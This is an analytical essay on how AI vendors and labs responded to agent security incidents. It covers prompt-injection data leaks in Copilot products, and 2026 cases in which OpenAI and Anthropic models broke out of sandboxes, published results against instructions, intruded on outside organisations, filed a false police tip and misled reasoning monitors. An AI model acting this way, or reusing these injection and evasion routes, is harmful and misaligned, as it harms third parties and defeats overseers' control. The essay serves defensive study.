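GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections*, published in August 2025, describes flaws that a GitHub researcher found during the company's own assessment of the Copilot Chat extension. Two of the agent's web tools could send a user's login token to an outside site without asking. GitHub and the VS Code team kept both tools but made them ask the user before opening a new address. In the same month, GitHub told Mayraz that his leak was fixed. Its response to the VS Code leaks was much lighter, although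 they involved comparable data.

### Reports that vendors turn down

In 2025 the security company Tenable found that a file's name could make the Copilot Chat extension follow hostile instructions inside the file and run code that sent data out. Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* rates the flaw as medium severity and reports that the vendor decided not to treat it as a vulnerability.

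Microsoft made that decision, although the product carries GitHub's name. GitHub had told Tenable to use HackerOne, which Tenable said it could not do. Tenable then found that the extension's instructions were to send reports to Microsoft, and it did so on 6 August. Microsoft asked for screenshots or a video, but Tenable did not see the request until September. On 3 October Microsoft replied that the behaviour matched the intended design of Workspace Trust.

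VS Code's Workspace Trust feature relies on the user to judge whether a project is safe. If the user opens a project in restricted mode, VS Code limits what can run automatically and disables some extensions, including Copilot Chat. Microsoft therefore held that a suitable switch already existed and that the user was responsible for using it.

This has some merit. Tenable's attack did not work every time, and some of the actions needed the user's approval. A malicious project can also do harm without any AI if a programmer runs its code. But restricted mode disables the whole assistant, and programmers may most want its help when they are trying to understand an unfamiliar project. Tenable also warns that users may approve an agent's actions quickly without fully understanding them.

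Tenable sent Microsoft a draft of its advisory and said it had just reproduced the attack. Microsoft then passed the data to its engineers, but Tenable still expected no fix.

GitHub turned down a different report from the security company PromptArmor, which showed that hostile text could make Copilot's command-line version download and run malware without the user's approval. According to PromptArmor's *GitHub Copilot CLI Downloads and Executes Malware*, GitHub confirmed the finding but called it "a known issue that does not present a significant security risk", adding that it might tighten the feature later.

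GitHub's bounty rules for Copilot help explain such refusals. GitHub expects that text in a project can influence an agent working on it, and it rejects reports that show only this. For an agent that proposes code changes, an eligible report has to show a change reaching a protected part of the project without the required human review. The test is whether the attacker got past a barrier that GitHub promises to maintain. CamoLeak, which carried private code to an outsider, clearly meets that test. Tenable's case is harder to classify because the barrier depended on the user's judgement.

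Some vendors don't reply. *Another Day, Another Leak*, by the security company VerSprite, describes a similar flaw in CodeGPT, another coding assistant. VerSprite reported it by email and on Discord in August 2025 and received no acknowledgement. A new version released six days later was still vulnerable.

### What a severity score measures

The usual severity score is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. Its base score combines how easy a flaw is to exploit with how much damage a successful attack does. The assessor records whether the attack works over a network, how complex it is, whether the attacker needs an account, and whether a victim has to do something. They then rate the loss of confidentiality, integrity (whether the attacker can alter data) and availability, and note whether the damage spreads beyond the vulnerable component.

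SearchLeak shows how much one of these judgements can matter. In version 3.1 of the system, its base score is:

3.595 + (8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × *u*), rounded up to one decimal place

The first number represents a serious loss of confidentiality and no other damage. The numbers in brackets represent an attack that works over a network, is simple and needs no account. The value of *u* is 0.62 if the victim has to act and 0.85 otherwise. Microsoft counted the victim's click, which gives 6.5, a medium score. CVEFeed's entry on the same flaw (2026) records that an analysis added on 8 June did not count the click, which gives 7.5, a high score. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw* (2026) attributes the higher score to the US National Vulnerability Database. Microsoft's score seems better, since the attack depends on a click.

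Microsoft's "Critical" label is on a separate scale from CVSS, so a headline may call a flaw critical when CVSS rates it medium. STAR Labs' *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) lists another Copilot leak that Microsoft labelled Critical, with a CVSS score of only 5.3.

CamoLeak's higher score, 9.6 against SearchLeak's 6.5, also doesn't show that it exposed more sensitive data. Under CVSS version 3.1, a flaw that only exposes data cannot score above 8.6. If Legit Security used that version, its 9.6 must include some other damage, probably the control over Copilot's answers that Mayraz also demonstrated.

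The base score omits how often attacks occur, how many people use the feature and what they would lose without it. CVSS has an optional adjustment for whether working attack code exists, but code can exist without anyone using it. A separate system, EPSS, estimates the probability that someone will observe exploitation in the next 30 days. For SearchLeak, STAR Labs lists an EPSS estimate of about 0.5 per cent for 21 June 2026. Microsoft had repaired the flaw by then, so the estimate is weak evidence of how dangerous it was before the repair.

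Measuring how often attacks happen requires observing real ones. Microsoft has found numerous attempts to plant product recommendations in assistants' memories through links containing ready-written prompts, the same entry point as SearchLeak. These attempts show that people already use the technique commercially, but not that they use it to steal email. Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta* cites a Google study of public web pages in which malicious injection attempts rose by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026. That figure doesn't show how many attempts succeeded. Sophos, a security company, still describes the best-known cases as mostly research demonstrations.

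Incident databases can blur the distinction between demonstrated attacks and actual losses. The OECD's AI incident monitor classifies CamoLeak as an incident in its entry *GitHub Copilot Chat Vulnerability Exposes Private Code and Secrets*. The entry's AI-generated explanation cites proof-of-concept attacks as evidence of harm. Anyone who used such entries to estimate how often agents leak data would count some successful demonstrations as losses.

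### Why GitHub removed images and kept other features

The table compares the five main cases. In each, the vendor acted on a researcher's demonstration, and the published accounts identify no victims.

| Case | Time to fix or refusal | Severity | Action | What the vendor said |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot Chat in VS Code, 2024 | 108 days | No score in the accounts | Blocked images, either all or those from untrusted sites | Confirmed the fix to the researcher |
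| Copilot Studio, 2025 | 62 days | Critical (Microsoft) | Mainly a prompt filter, according to Zenity's tests | Gave no details of the fix |
| Copilot Chat on GitHub's website, 2025 | 45 to 74 days from discovery | 9.6 (Legit Security) | Disabled all images | Told the researcher that it had stopped misuse of its image service |
| Tenable's file-name report, 2025 | 58 days | Medium (Tenable) | None | The behaviour matched the intended design |
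| SearchLeak, 2026 | Report date not given | Critical; 6.5 (Microsoft) | Repaired on Microsoft's servers | Fully mitigated; customers need do nothing |

Severity may help to explain which reports lead to action, since the only refusal in the table concerns the only flaw rated medium overall. But Tenable assigned that rating itself, and a vendor that doesn't accept a flaw has no reason to score it. Severity explains the choice of remedy less well. Microsoft called both the Copilot Studio flaw and SearchLeak critical, yet it kept the affected products running. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* mentions another Copilot leak, EchoLeak, which scored 9.3 and needed no click. Microsoft also continued to offer Copilot after EchoLeak.

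Press coverage can't have prompted GitHub's shutdown, because the articles that the OECD lists appeared between 8 and 10 October 2025, about eight weeks after the fix. Microsoft also repaired SearchLeak and the Copilot Studio flaw before the researchers published. The prospect of publication may still have mattered, because these vendors knew that the researchers could go public. Microsoft took a renewed interest in Tenable's report just after reading the draft, which fits that explanation, but Tenable had also supplied new evidence that the attack still worked.

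The better explanation is how easily the vendor could separate the leaking feature from the product's main purpose. A programmer who asks Copilot Chat about some code mostly needs text, which it can still provide without images. A narrower restriction had also just failed on GitHub's website, which gave the company a reason to doubt another one. SearchLeak involved a failed restriction too, but there the data came from searching email and files, which is what customers buy the product to do. The web tools in VS Code fall in between. A coding agent often has to look things up, so GitHub kept the tools and accepted the interruptions of a confirmation message.

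This is an inference from a few decisions at two related companies, neither of which published its reasoning. None of the accounts includes the number of people who used images in Copilot Chat, which GitHub would have needed to work out how much the shutdown affected users.

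## How did AI companies decide when their own agents caused the incident?

In the Copilot cases, a researcher demonstrated an attack and the vendor decided how to respond. In 2026, by contrast, agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were running themselves entered other organisations' systems without permission, and no attacker had tricked them into it. Each company was the vendor, deployer and administrator of its own agents, so it could switch off whatever it chose.

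Most of the incidents arose during evaluations or reinforcement learning. An evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves, and a company may run the same one thousands of times. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and software rewards good results. Each task has an environment, which supplies the files, tools and scoring. Agents in both often need to run code, and some tasks also require internet access.

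### OpenAI withdraws a long-running model

OpenAI had designed an internal model to work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry, and some OpenAI staff were using it under monitoring. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 20 July 2026) reports that the model behaved in ways that earlier tests had not revealed. Previous models stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes got past it. It once published its results on a public website, despite instructions to share them only on an internal channel.

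OpenAI withdrew the whole model from its staff instead of removing a tool. It had concluded that controls on single actions can miss a harmful sequence, because each step may look acceptable by itself. Most tool restrictions have this weakness because they check one call at a time. OpenAI also quickly closed the public submission, but other people had already seen the results and built on them, which withdrawing the model could not undo.

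Before restoring access, OpenAI wrote new tests based on the failures and trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks. It also added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it until the user has reviewed what the agent is doing. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be low-severity.

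That judgement is open to question. One of the missed commands would have stopped every program the model had permission to stop on that machine, and it did no damage only because it timed out. OpenAI also acknowledges that a replay may not reproduce the original behaviour, because a model's output varies and the reconstruction was imperfect. A trouble-free replay is therefore fairly weak evidence that the problem is gone.

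OpenAI restored limited access several weeks before it published the account, and said it had seen no serious circumvention since. It made the first version of the monitor deliberately strict and has been adjusting it to interrupt people less. OpenAI gives no exact dates for when it withdrew or restored access.

### OpenAI suspends code execution and internet tools

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the working systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part, so this was a real incident rather than a proof of concept.

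OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) reports that immediately after the incident, the company stopped running its most advanced models in its research computing clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. The restriction applied to these capabilities regardless of which of those models was involved. It was very broad, because much AI research consists of letting a model write code and then running it.

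OpenAI restored a more limited and secure way to run code "fairly quickly". It then reviewed each workload to decide whether that workload could safely resume. Some returned under the new controls, while others needed further changes. OpenAI now requires stronger sandboxes for any work that runs code written by a model. It has also added network controls so that breaking into one workload does not, by itself, give access to the internet or to other internal networks.

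The incident also exposed a gap in OpenAI's monitoring, which had not covered every evaluation or training run that used tools. The company had concentrated on its staff's use of advanced models and on its largest training runs, which it considered the riskiest work, but the Hugging Face breach happened during an evaluation. OpenAI extended the monitoring to all evaluations and reinforcement learning with tools for models above a certain capability. This takes computing power equal to about 20 per cent of what the monitored models use. The company will not bill customers for it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

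On 7 August, OpenAI made a second decision: it paused all internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, including isolated testing and restricted access to networks and tools. Astra was an unreleased model that had played no part in the Hugging Face breach. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes the company saying it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities, meaning an ability to carry out exceptionally dangerous attacks. Nothing had gone wrong with Astra, so OpenAI based this decision on assessed risk, though it made it while responding to the breach.

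Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had determined that Astra presented a critical risk and that the company's rules then required a pause. OpenAI itself said only that Astra "may" meet the threshold, and its published rule requires adequate safeguards during development, which does not necessarily mean stopping all development. But the company has a policy of sometimes treating a model as dangerous when it cannot show otherwise, and it seems to have followed that policy here.

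OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and put its largest planned training run on hold. It attributes the slowdown to the Hugging Face breach, the finding about Astra and the speed of its own research, without saying how much each contributed. Fortune calls it the first time that OpenAI had paused parts of AI development over safety. (The earlier withdrawal had restricted the use of a finished model.)

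Some conditions for resuming work were more precise than others. Astra's workloads could resume once they met the new security standard, and OpenAI moved safety research to the new environments first. On 18 August, a significant number of workloads had still not resumed. Before resuming the largest training run, OpenAI wanted smaller runs and more evidence that the model behaved as intended, but it did not publish how much evidence would be enough.

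### Anthropic stops its cyber evaluations

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that OpenAI's disclosure of an incident prompted Anthropic to search its own records for similar cases. On 23 July, the first day of the search, staff found transcripts (step-by-step records of a model's work) in which Claude might have reached the internet from a test environment that should have been sealed. Anthropic stopped all cyber evaluations that day and identified three incidents the next day.

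The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computer and find a hidden piece of text. An outside firm, Irregular, had built the environments. According to its instructions, Claude was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Over six runs, three models entered the systems of three real organisations. In the most serious case, a model gained access to a database holding several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems.

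Everyone involved thought that internet access was off. Saying so in the instructions could not turn it off, and may have made matters worse, because the models often treated real systems as part of the exercise in their written reasoning. Anthropic acknowledged that checking every connection before the tests might have prevented the incidents, and that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

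Anthropic told Irregular and began contacting the affected organisations on 27 July. By 30 July it had reached two of the three, and neither had noticed the intrusion. If Anthropic had waited for a complaint before stopping the evaluations, they might have continued for a long time.

On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that one of the same models, Claude Mythos 5, had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own testing. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access for that test, so better sealing of sandboxes would not have prevented the actions.

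### How Anthropic's evaluations and training returned

*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, describes how Anthropic resumed paused activities in stages, starting with internal cyber evaluations. During the pause, Anthropic built a classifier, a program that detects when a model tries to escape its environment or unexpectedly gains internet access. The classifier blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its high-risk internal tests to stronger sandboxes.

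Anthropic's outside partners had to accept a set of conditions before resuming cyber evaluations of unreleased models:

- The sandbox has no internet access by default, and the partner checks this before every evaluation.
- The partner first has the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox, under close supervision and without internet access.
- The partner confirms that the task has a solution, because an agent with an impossible task is more likely to look outside the permitted area.
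- The instructions state what the model may and may not do, for example "You should not access the internet", instead of claiming that it has no access.
- A monitor watches the run and ends it if the model leaves the permitted area.

Exceptions were possible. If an evaluation needed the internet, Anthropic would work with the partner to determine whether they could reliably detect and stop a run that went too far. These case-by-case risk assessments left some live access in place.

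Anthropic also paused, for several weeks, the higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for its unreleased models. By 31 August most of the training had resumed with a similar classifier. Some environments remained off until a person had reviewed them, and others were off pending an improved classifier.

Anthropic had used a comparable pause in April, when it froze all changes to its training environments for about a month because it was producing them faster than its systems could check them. It flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments for faults, such as tasks that a model could cheat on, and returned each one to training only after repair. Anthropic suspects that this work prevented worse incidents, but it found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, leaving faulty environments in use for longer.

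In a separate effort that also began in April, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Each team had to meet "strict exit criteria" before returning to its usual work. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) mentions these criteria alongside the training pause, but they were not conditions for restarting training. Most teams had met their criteria by early summer, before Anthropic discovered the July incidents. The effort had overlooked evaluations, particularly those run in outside firms' environments.

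In August, when OpenAI announced its slowdown, The Next Web reported that Anthropic said it did not need to slow down. Anthropic's own pause in higher-risk training was probably in effect at the time. Both can be true if Anthropic meant its overall pace of development, but anyone who heard only the statement would not have known that some training had stopped.

### OpenAI stops again in September

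On 20 September an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access from a training environment that was supposed to block it, and used it to contact an outside chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and nobody halted the run by hand until about two and a half hours later.

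This time the consequences outside OpenAI were apparently small, but two of its new safeguards, the barrier around the environment and the automatic stop, had failed. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models and any use of them with tools. It would resume only after staff had confirmed that the repairs worked and further attempts to break the new barriers were complete. OpenAI would not continue training the model involved and planned to train a replacement from scratch, with additional work on its behaviour.

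The pause lasted until 1 October, when reinforcement learning and internal use of the models resumed with additional safeguards, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, a 23 October Reuters report carried by KSL. (The report dates the incident to 2 September, which seems to be an error.) OpenAI restored most of what it had switched off, but training no longer had live internet access.

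According to IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026), OpenAI explained the offline rule by citing the current limits of alignment research (work on making models behave as people intend), of monitoring and of the security of internet infrastructure. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) links the decision to a series of incidents. If the reasons are as general as OpenAI says, repairing the September network fault would not be enough to justify restoring access.

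OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes an "offline world" for training and a large programme in which its own models tried to break out of it. The models found further weaknesses, including new routes to the internet. Outside evaluators also found several. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, reported new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. The Reuters report does not make clear whether they found them before or after training resumed. Either way, the discoveries support OpenAI's decision to combine the offline rule with other controls, since a model may find a way to turn a forbidden capability back on.

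The rule that training takes place offline still applied in November, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on safeguards that OpenAI announced on 18 November. Work now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and an order to halt must be carried out within 35 seconds.

These restrictions apply to OpenAI's research, not to customers' use of released models. The company treats the two differently partly because a model in development may not have finished its safety training. ChatGPT users can still let an agent browse the web, even though OpenAI does not let its most advanced models do so during training.

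### Anthropic ends live internet access for evaluations

Anthropic's August rules focused on cyber evaluations. In October the company disclosed unintended actions in much more ordinary tasks, such as filling in a web form or identifying the place in a photograph. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Cuts Live Internet Access for Internal AI Tests* (2026) reports that several models interfered with real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In some cases the models bypassed limits on the tool they used to fetch web pages.

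On 18 July, one of the models, Claude Haiku 4.5, visited a page about an unsolved murder and sent the Philadelphia police a false tip, claiming to have seen someone who matched a description. Its instructions prohibited entering personal data, creating accounts, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not clearly prohibit sending an ordinary form. An employee told to test a website would probably have known not to send the police a false tip.

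The police system marked the tip as spam. Anthropic found it on 28 September and told the department on 7 October. The police called the delay unacceptable. The New York Times, as cited by The Hacker News, also reported that Anthropic's agents had filled in 20 visa applications on the US State Department's website. The applications were incomplete, and nobody processed them.

On 9 October Anthropic announced that it was ending live internet access for all its internal evaluations until further notice. This went much further than the August rules, which had allowed exceptions. The variety of the cases explains the decision better than their severity, since Anthropic described them as having "minimal real-world impact". Banning web forms after the police tip would not have addressed the other cases, and the existing limits on fetching pages had already failed. The failure of a narrower restriction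 made a complete one more attractive, as with GitHub's decision to turn off all images.

Haiku sent the false tip before Anthropic introduced the August safeguards, so the tip doesn't show that they failed, only that they covered too few kinds of task. The October decision may have a similar gap. Anthropic's disclosure covered both evaluations and internal use of Claude, but the announced ban covers only evaluations.

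The announcement set no date for ending the ban. According to the headline of Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026), the ban will last until Anthropic can guarantee control of its agents. That is a demanding condition, and it is hard to see how a company would prove it had been met. No report of a reversal had appeared by early December, so the ban apparently still holds.

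### What the transcript reviews could find

Anthropic's decisions depended on its ability to find incidents in its records. The July review covered 141,006 runs and found three incidents across six runs, or about one run in 23,500. That figure is a poor estimate of how often an agent with internet access will misuse it, because the total includes every run in which Claude could have had access, and Anthropic has not published how many actually had it. If only a few hundred did, the rate of misuse among them was far higher.

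The July review also missed an incident. Anthropic wanted to disclose quickly, so it had an AI agent search for relevant transcripts, and the agent overlooked a set from runs with internet access. Staff found this set in August while assembling transcripts for METR's independent review. Anthropic then identified a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems. The same partner had built that evaluation.

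Anthropic next searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many evaluations unrelated to cyber security. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (about 2 per cent), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

Finding all four incidents is encouraging, but Anthropic already knew what they looked like, and the search could still have missed unfamiliar kinds of misconduct. The result also did not rule out less severe cases, and Anthropic classed the ones it disclosed in October as less severe. It is unclear whether the 481 million transcripts included the false police tip.

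Another difficulty with using Claude as the reviewer is that it may accept an agent's mistaken account of its situation. Anthropic tested whether some of its newer monitors, which read a model's written reasoning after a run, would have caught the earlier incidents. These monitors missed the incident involving Mythos 5 because they too accepted the model's repeated statements that its surroundings were simulated. The monitors that check actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably, which is a good reason to judge an agent by its actions, regardless of its explanation.

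The delays between an incident and its discovery varied enormously.

| Incident | Happened | Discovered | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: early Opus 4.6 enters outside systems | January | August | About seven months |
| Anthropic: earliest of the three incidents reported in July | April | 24 July | About three months |
| Anthropic: false police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 72 days |
| OpenAI: research model reaches the internet | 20 September | 20 September | Within 15 minutes |

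The comparison is somewhat unfair to Anthropic, because OpenAI's fast alert came after it had expanded its monitoring, while all of Anthropic's incidents in the table happened before it introduced its new controls. OpenAI has also had long delays. TechSpot reports that an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government website in June, and that the authorities heard about it only in September. By late October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, and official investigations had begun.

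Until someone discovers an incident, nobody has a reason to switch anything off. Anthropic continued to run cyber evaluations for about six months after the January incident, and three more incidents followed. A monitor that caught the first one might have prevented the others. Once Anthropic saw suspicious transcripts, it stopped its evaluations in less than a day, so the speed of discovery probably mattered more to the outcome than the speed of the decision.

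Anthropic also changed its interpretation of the evidence. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because the models had written in their reasoning that the internet was simulated. In September it concluded that it had trusted those statements too much. When researchers edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model still took harmful actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

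The new explanation affects what should be switched off. Closing the connection would be enough if the configuration was the whole problem, but if the model is also reckless, it may cause harm wherever it has legitimate access. Anthropic tested for this in a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted area. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of attempts, and two newer models in about 30 per cent. The newer models acted only after correctly stating that the exercise was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the figures mean for real systems. Even so, the 30 per cent rate is a strong reason not to rely on the newer models' better behaviour alone.

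Anthropic still believes that the four incidents would not have happened if the environments had been offline as intended, so the July and September explanations both support cutting internet access during tests. Under the July explanation, a sound sandbox would be enough to justify restoring access, but under the September one, evidence about the model would also be needed.

### Who gave the order?

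OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out a formal process for the company's most serious safety decisions. A Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, recommends what safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* adds that the advisory group can recommend approving a release, testing further or strengthening the safeguards.

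OpenAI (2025) says the board committee began in May 2024. It later became independent, with Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, as its chair. OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* lists its other original members as the chief executive of Quora, a retired US Army general and a former general counsel of Sony. The company's leaders brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases, so the executives who make the decision also supply much of the information the committee can use to judge it.

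This chain suits a decision such as the Astra pause, which depended on whether a model had reached a defined level of danger. But in its public statements about Astra, OpenAI uses "we" throughout and does not report what the advisory group recommended or whether the board committee took part.

Incidents follow a different procedure. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* refers to an incident response plan, which sets out how staff assess an event's severity and whom they notify. Response teams investigate the event and, if necessary, act to contain it. The framework's description of incident response does not identify who can order a shutdown or who must agree before work resumes. OpenAI's August monitoring rules are more specific: the safety, security and research teams that receive an urgent alert should pause the activity if they cannot dismiss the alert in time.

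In its account of the September incident, TechSpot does not name the person who acknowledged the alert or the one who eventually stopped the run. The public accounts also do not show why the first person didn't stop it. They may have assumed that the automatic shutdown had worked, lacked the authority to stop an expensive training run, or spent the time looking for someone who had it. Depending on the reason, the remedy could be a clearer display, a change in who may stop a run, or a better list of contacts.

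The public accounts also leave out who ordered the wider pause and who decided on 1 October that OpenAI had met its own conditions. On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any training run of this kind. Such documents would record the reasoning, and perhaps who was responsible for it. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration, and it has not published one for the October restart. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, has a section on responding to and disclosing incidents, so the company has continued to develop these procedures.

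Anthropic's July and August posts also do not name the person or committee that stopped the cyber evaluations, paused the training environments or approved their return. According to the August post, the security team directed the company-wide effort in April, which took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. This suggests the team had considerable authority, but not that it gave the order in July.

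METR may be able to find out. Its agreement with Anthropic runs for an initial eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and allows employees to share confidential information with the investigators.

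## How can the decision be made before an incident?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic decided which capabilities to switch off only after their agents had entered other organisations' systems. Some of the work of deciding can be done before an incident, because an agent's list of tools shows what an attacker could make it do.

### Three rules applied to one email agent

Suppose an agent manages one person's email. Its five tools let it read new messages, search old ones, send messages, delete messages and open web pages. The owner wants a summary of the new mail each morning, with suggested replies.

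Under least privilege, a long-established rule of computer security, a person or program gets only the access that the task requires. Summaries and suggested replies require only reading and searching, so the owner would remove the other three tools. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies' security staff, suggests testing the result by identifying the most consequential thing the agent can complete before somebody else has to make a decision. With all five tools, the email agent could send the contents of the mailbox to a stranger. With only the reading and searching tools, the worst it could do is produce a misleading summary, provided that the window showing the summary doesn't load outside images.

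The weakness of least privilege is that a broader task justifies more tools. If the owner also wants the agent to answer routine messages by itself, the agent needs the sending tool, and least privilege gives no reason to remove it. OpenAI tells companies to review each capability both alone and in combination with others, because an agent with access to sensitive data can leak it once it can also send messages.

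In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) describes how an attacker can steal data through an agent that has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. In his example, the attacker emails the agent and asks it to forward the owner's password-reset messages and then delete them. Willison advises people who combine tools never to let one agent have all three capabilities.

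The email agent's new messages are both private data and untrusted content, so the two are hard to separate. That leaves outside communication to cut off, so the sending tool has to be removed. The web tool does too, since a page's address can carry data out. Willison's rule is about data theft, and deleting a message sends nothing out, so the deleting tool can stay. An attacker could still use it to destroy the owner's mail.

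Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's idea and on a similar rule for the Chromium browser. Meta recommends that an agent working without supervision have no more than two of these properties in a session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy input.
- **B:** it can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate with the outside.

Property C is broader than outside communication, so under Meta's rule the deleting tool counts as well.

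| Tool | Least privilege, for summaries and suggestions | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read new messages | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| Search old messages | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| Send messages | Remove | Remove | Remove, or require approval |
| Delete messages | Remove | Keep | Remove, or require approval |
| Open web pages | Remove | Remove | Remove, or require approval |

The table covers the case where the owner gives up property C. In Meta's example of an assistant called Email-Bot, a developer could give up A or B instead. Without A, the agent reads messages only from trusted senders, such as close friends. Without B, it works in a test environment with no real data. Neither would suit most people, because a friend can forward hostile text or lose control of an account, and an agent that can't see the real mailbox can't summarise it.

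Other agents need different restrictions. Meta suggests that a research assistant that browses the open web should run in a sandboxed browser that isn't logged in to anything. A coding agent with access to a company's internal systems can keep its powerful tools if a filter admits only text from trusted authors. An agent can also change its properties during a session. It might start on the open web and then permanently give up outside communication before it opens any internal system. The change has to be permanent because any hostile text the agent has read stays in the session.

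If a task needs all three properties, Meta requires supervision, either by a person who approves actions or by "another reliable means of validation". Human approval may be much less reliable than it sounds. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, describes an August 2026 Anthropic study in which 1,053 paid developers used a coding agent. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the developers refused it. Anthropic's auto mode, in which software decides whether to block an action, would have blocked 89 per cent of these commands.

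Anthropic had an interest in that result, because it was making auto mode the default in most Claude Code plans. An email to a stranger is also probably easier to judge than a shell command. But if most developers approve a dangerous command, an approval step is a poor substitute for removing a tool the task doesn't need.

Meta presents its Rule of Two as a supplement to least privilege, and the email agent shows why both are useful. The Rule of Two alone would let the agent delete messages with approval, even though nobody asked it to delete anything. An agent that answers mail could still send private data to a stranger under least privilege alone. An owner can apply least privilege first and then check the remaining tools for a dangerous combination.

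Even a safe-looking list of tools can't express every limit. OpenAI's guide describes an agent that processes invoices, notices that a subscription is about to lapse, and pays the renewal so that its work can continue. The supplier and the amount may both be within its permissions, but nobody authorised it to enter into a new contract. OpenAI recommends a separate approval for such commitments, while routine invoices go through automatically.

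### ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode

Lockdown Mode applies similar reasoning to a product with very many users. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it in February for large organisations, schools, healthcare providers and teachers. The announcement describes a general risk and mentions no incident. Personal accounts and small businesses began to get the mode in June. OpenAI designed it for people such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and says most users don't need it.

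| Feature | In Lockdown Mode | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Web browsing | Saved pages only | Search, with gaps and outdated results |
| Images | ChatGPT may not show them in ordinary answers or fetch them from the web | Uploading images and generating new ones |
| Deep research, including shopping research | Off | Ordinary questions and answers |
| Agent mode | Off | Ordinary questions and answers |
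| Canvas, a workspace for text and code | The user cannot let its code use the network | Work that needs no network access |
| File downloads for data analysis | Off | Analysis of files that the user uploads |

On personal accounts, Lockdown Mode also blocks ChatGPT's finance and shopping-agent features. The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* reports that turning on Lockdown Mode turns off Developer Mode, and vice versa.

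These restrictions all limit how data can leave ChatGPT. ChatGPT can still read a hostile instruction in a saved page or an uploaded file. OpenAI calls prompt injection "a challenging research problem", whereas a rule that blocks network requests works whatever text ChatGPT has read. The company therefore tries to stop the attack at its last stage, when the data would leave.

The same reasoning explains why OpenAI keeps some features in a reduced form and removes others. OpenAI says it disables a feature entirely when it can't give a strong deterministic guarantee that data will stay safe. It can give that guarantee for browsing by serving saved pages from its own network. Agent mode has to act on live websites, so it has no obvious equivalent to saved pages.

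This choice means an injection can still corrupt an answer. For example, Lockdown Mode doesn't stop a hostile instruction in an uploaded contract from making ChatGPT misstate the notice period. It therefore helps a lawyer more with protecting confidentiality than with avoiding false summaries.

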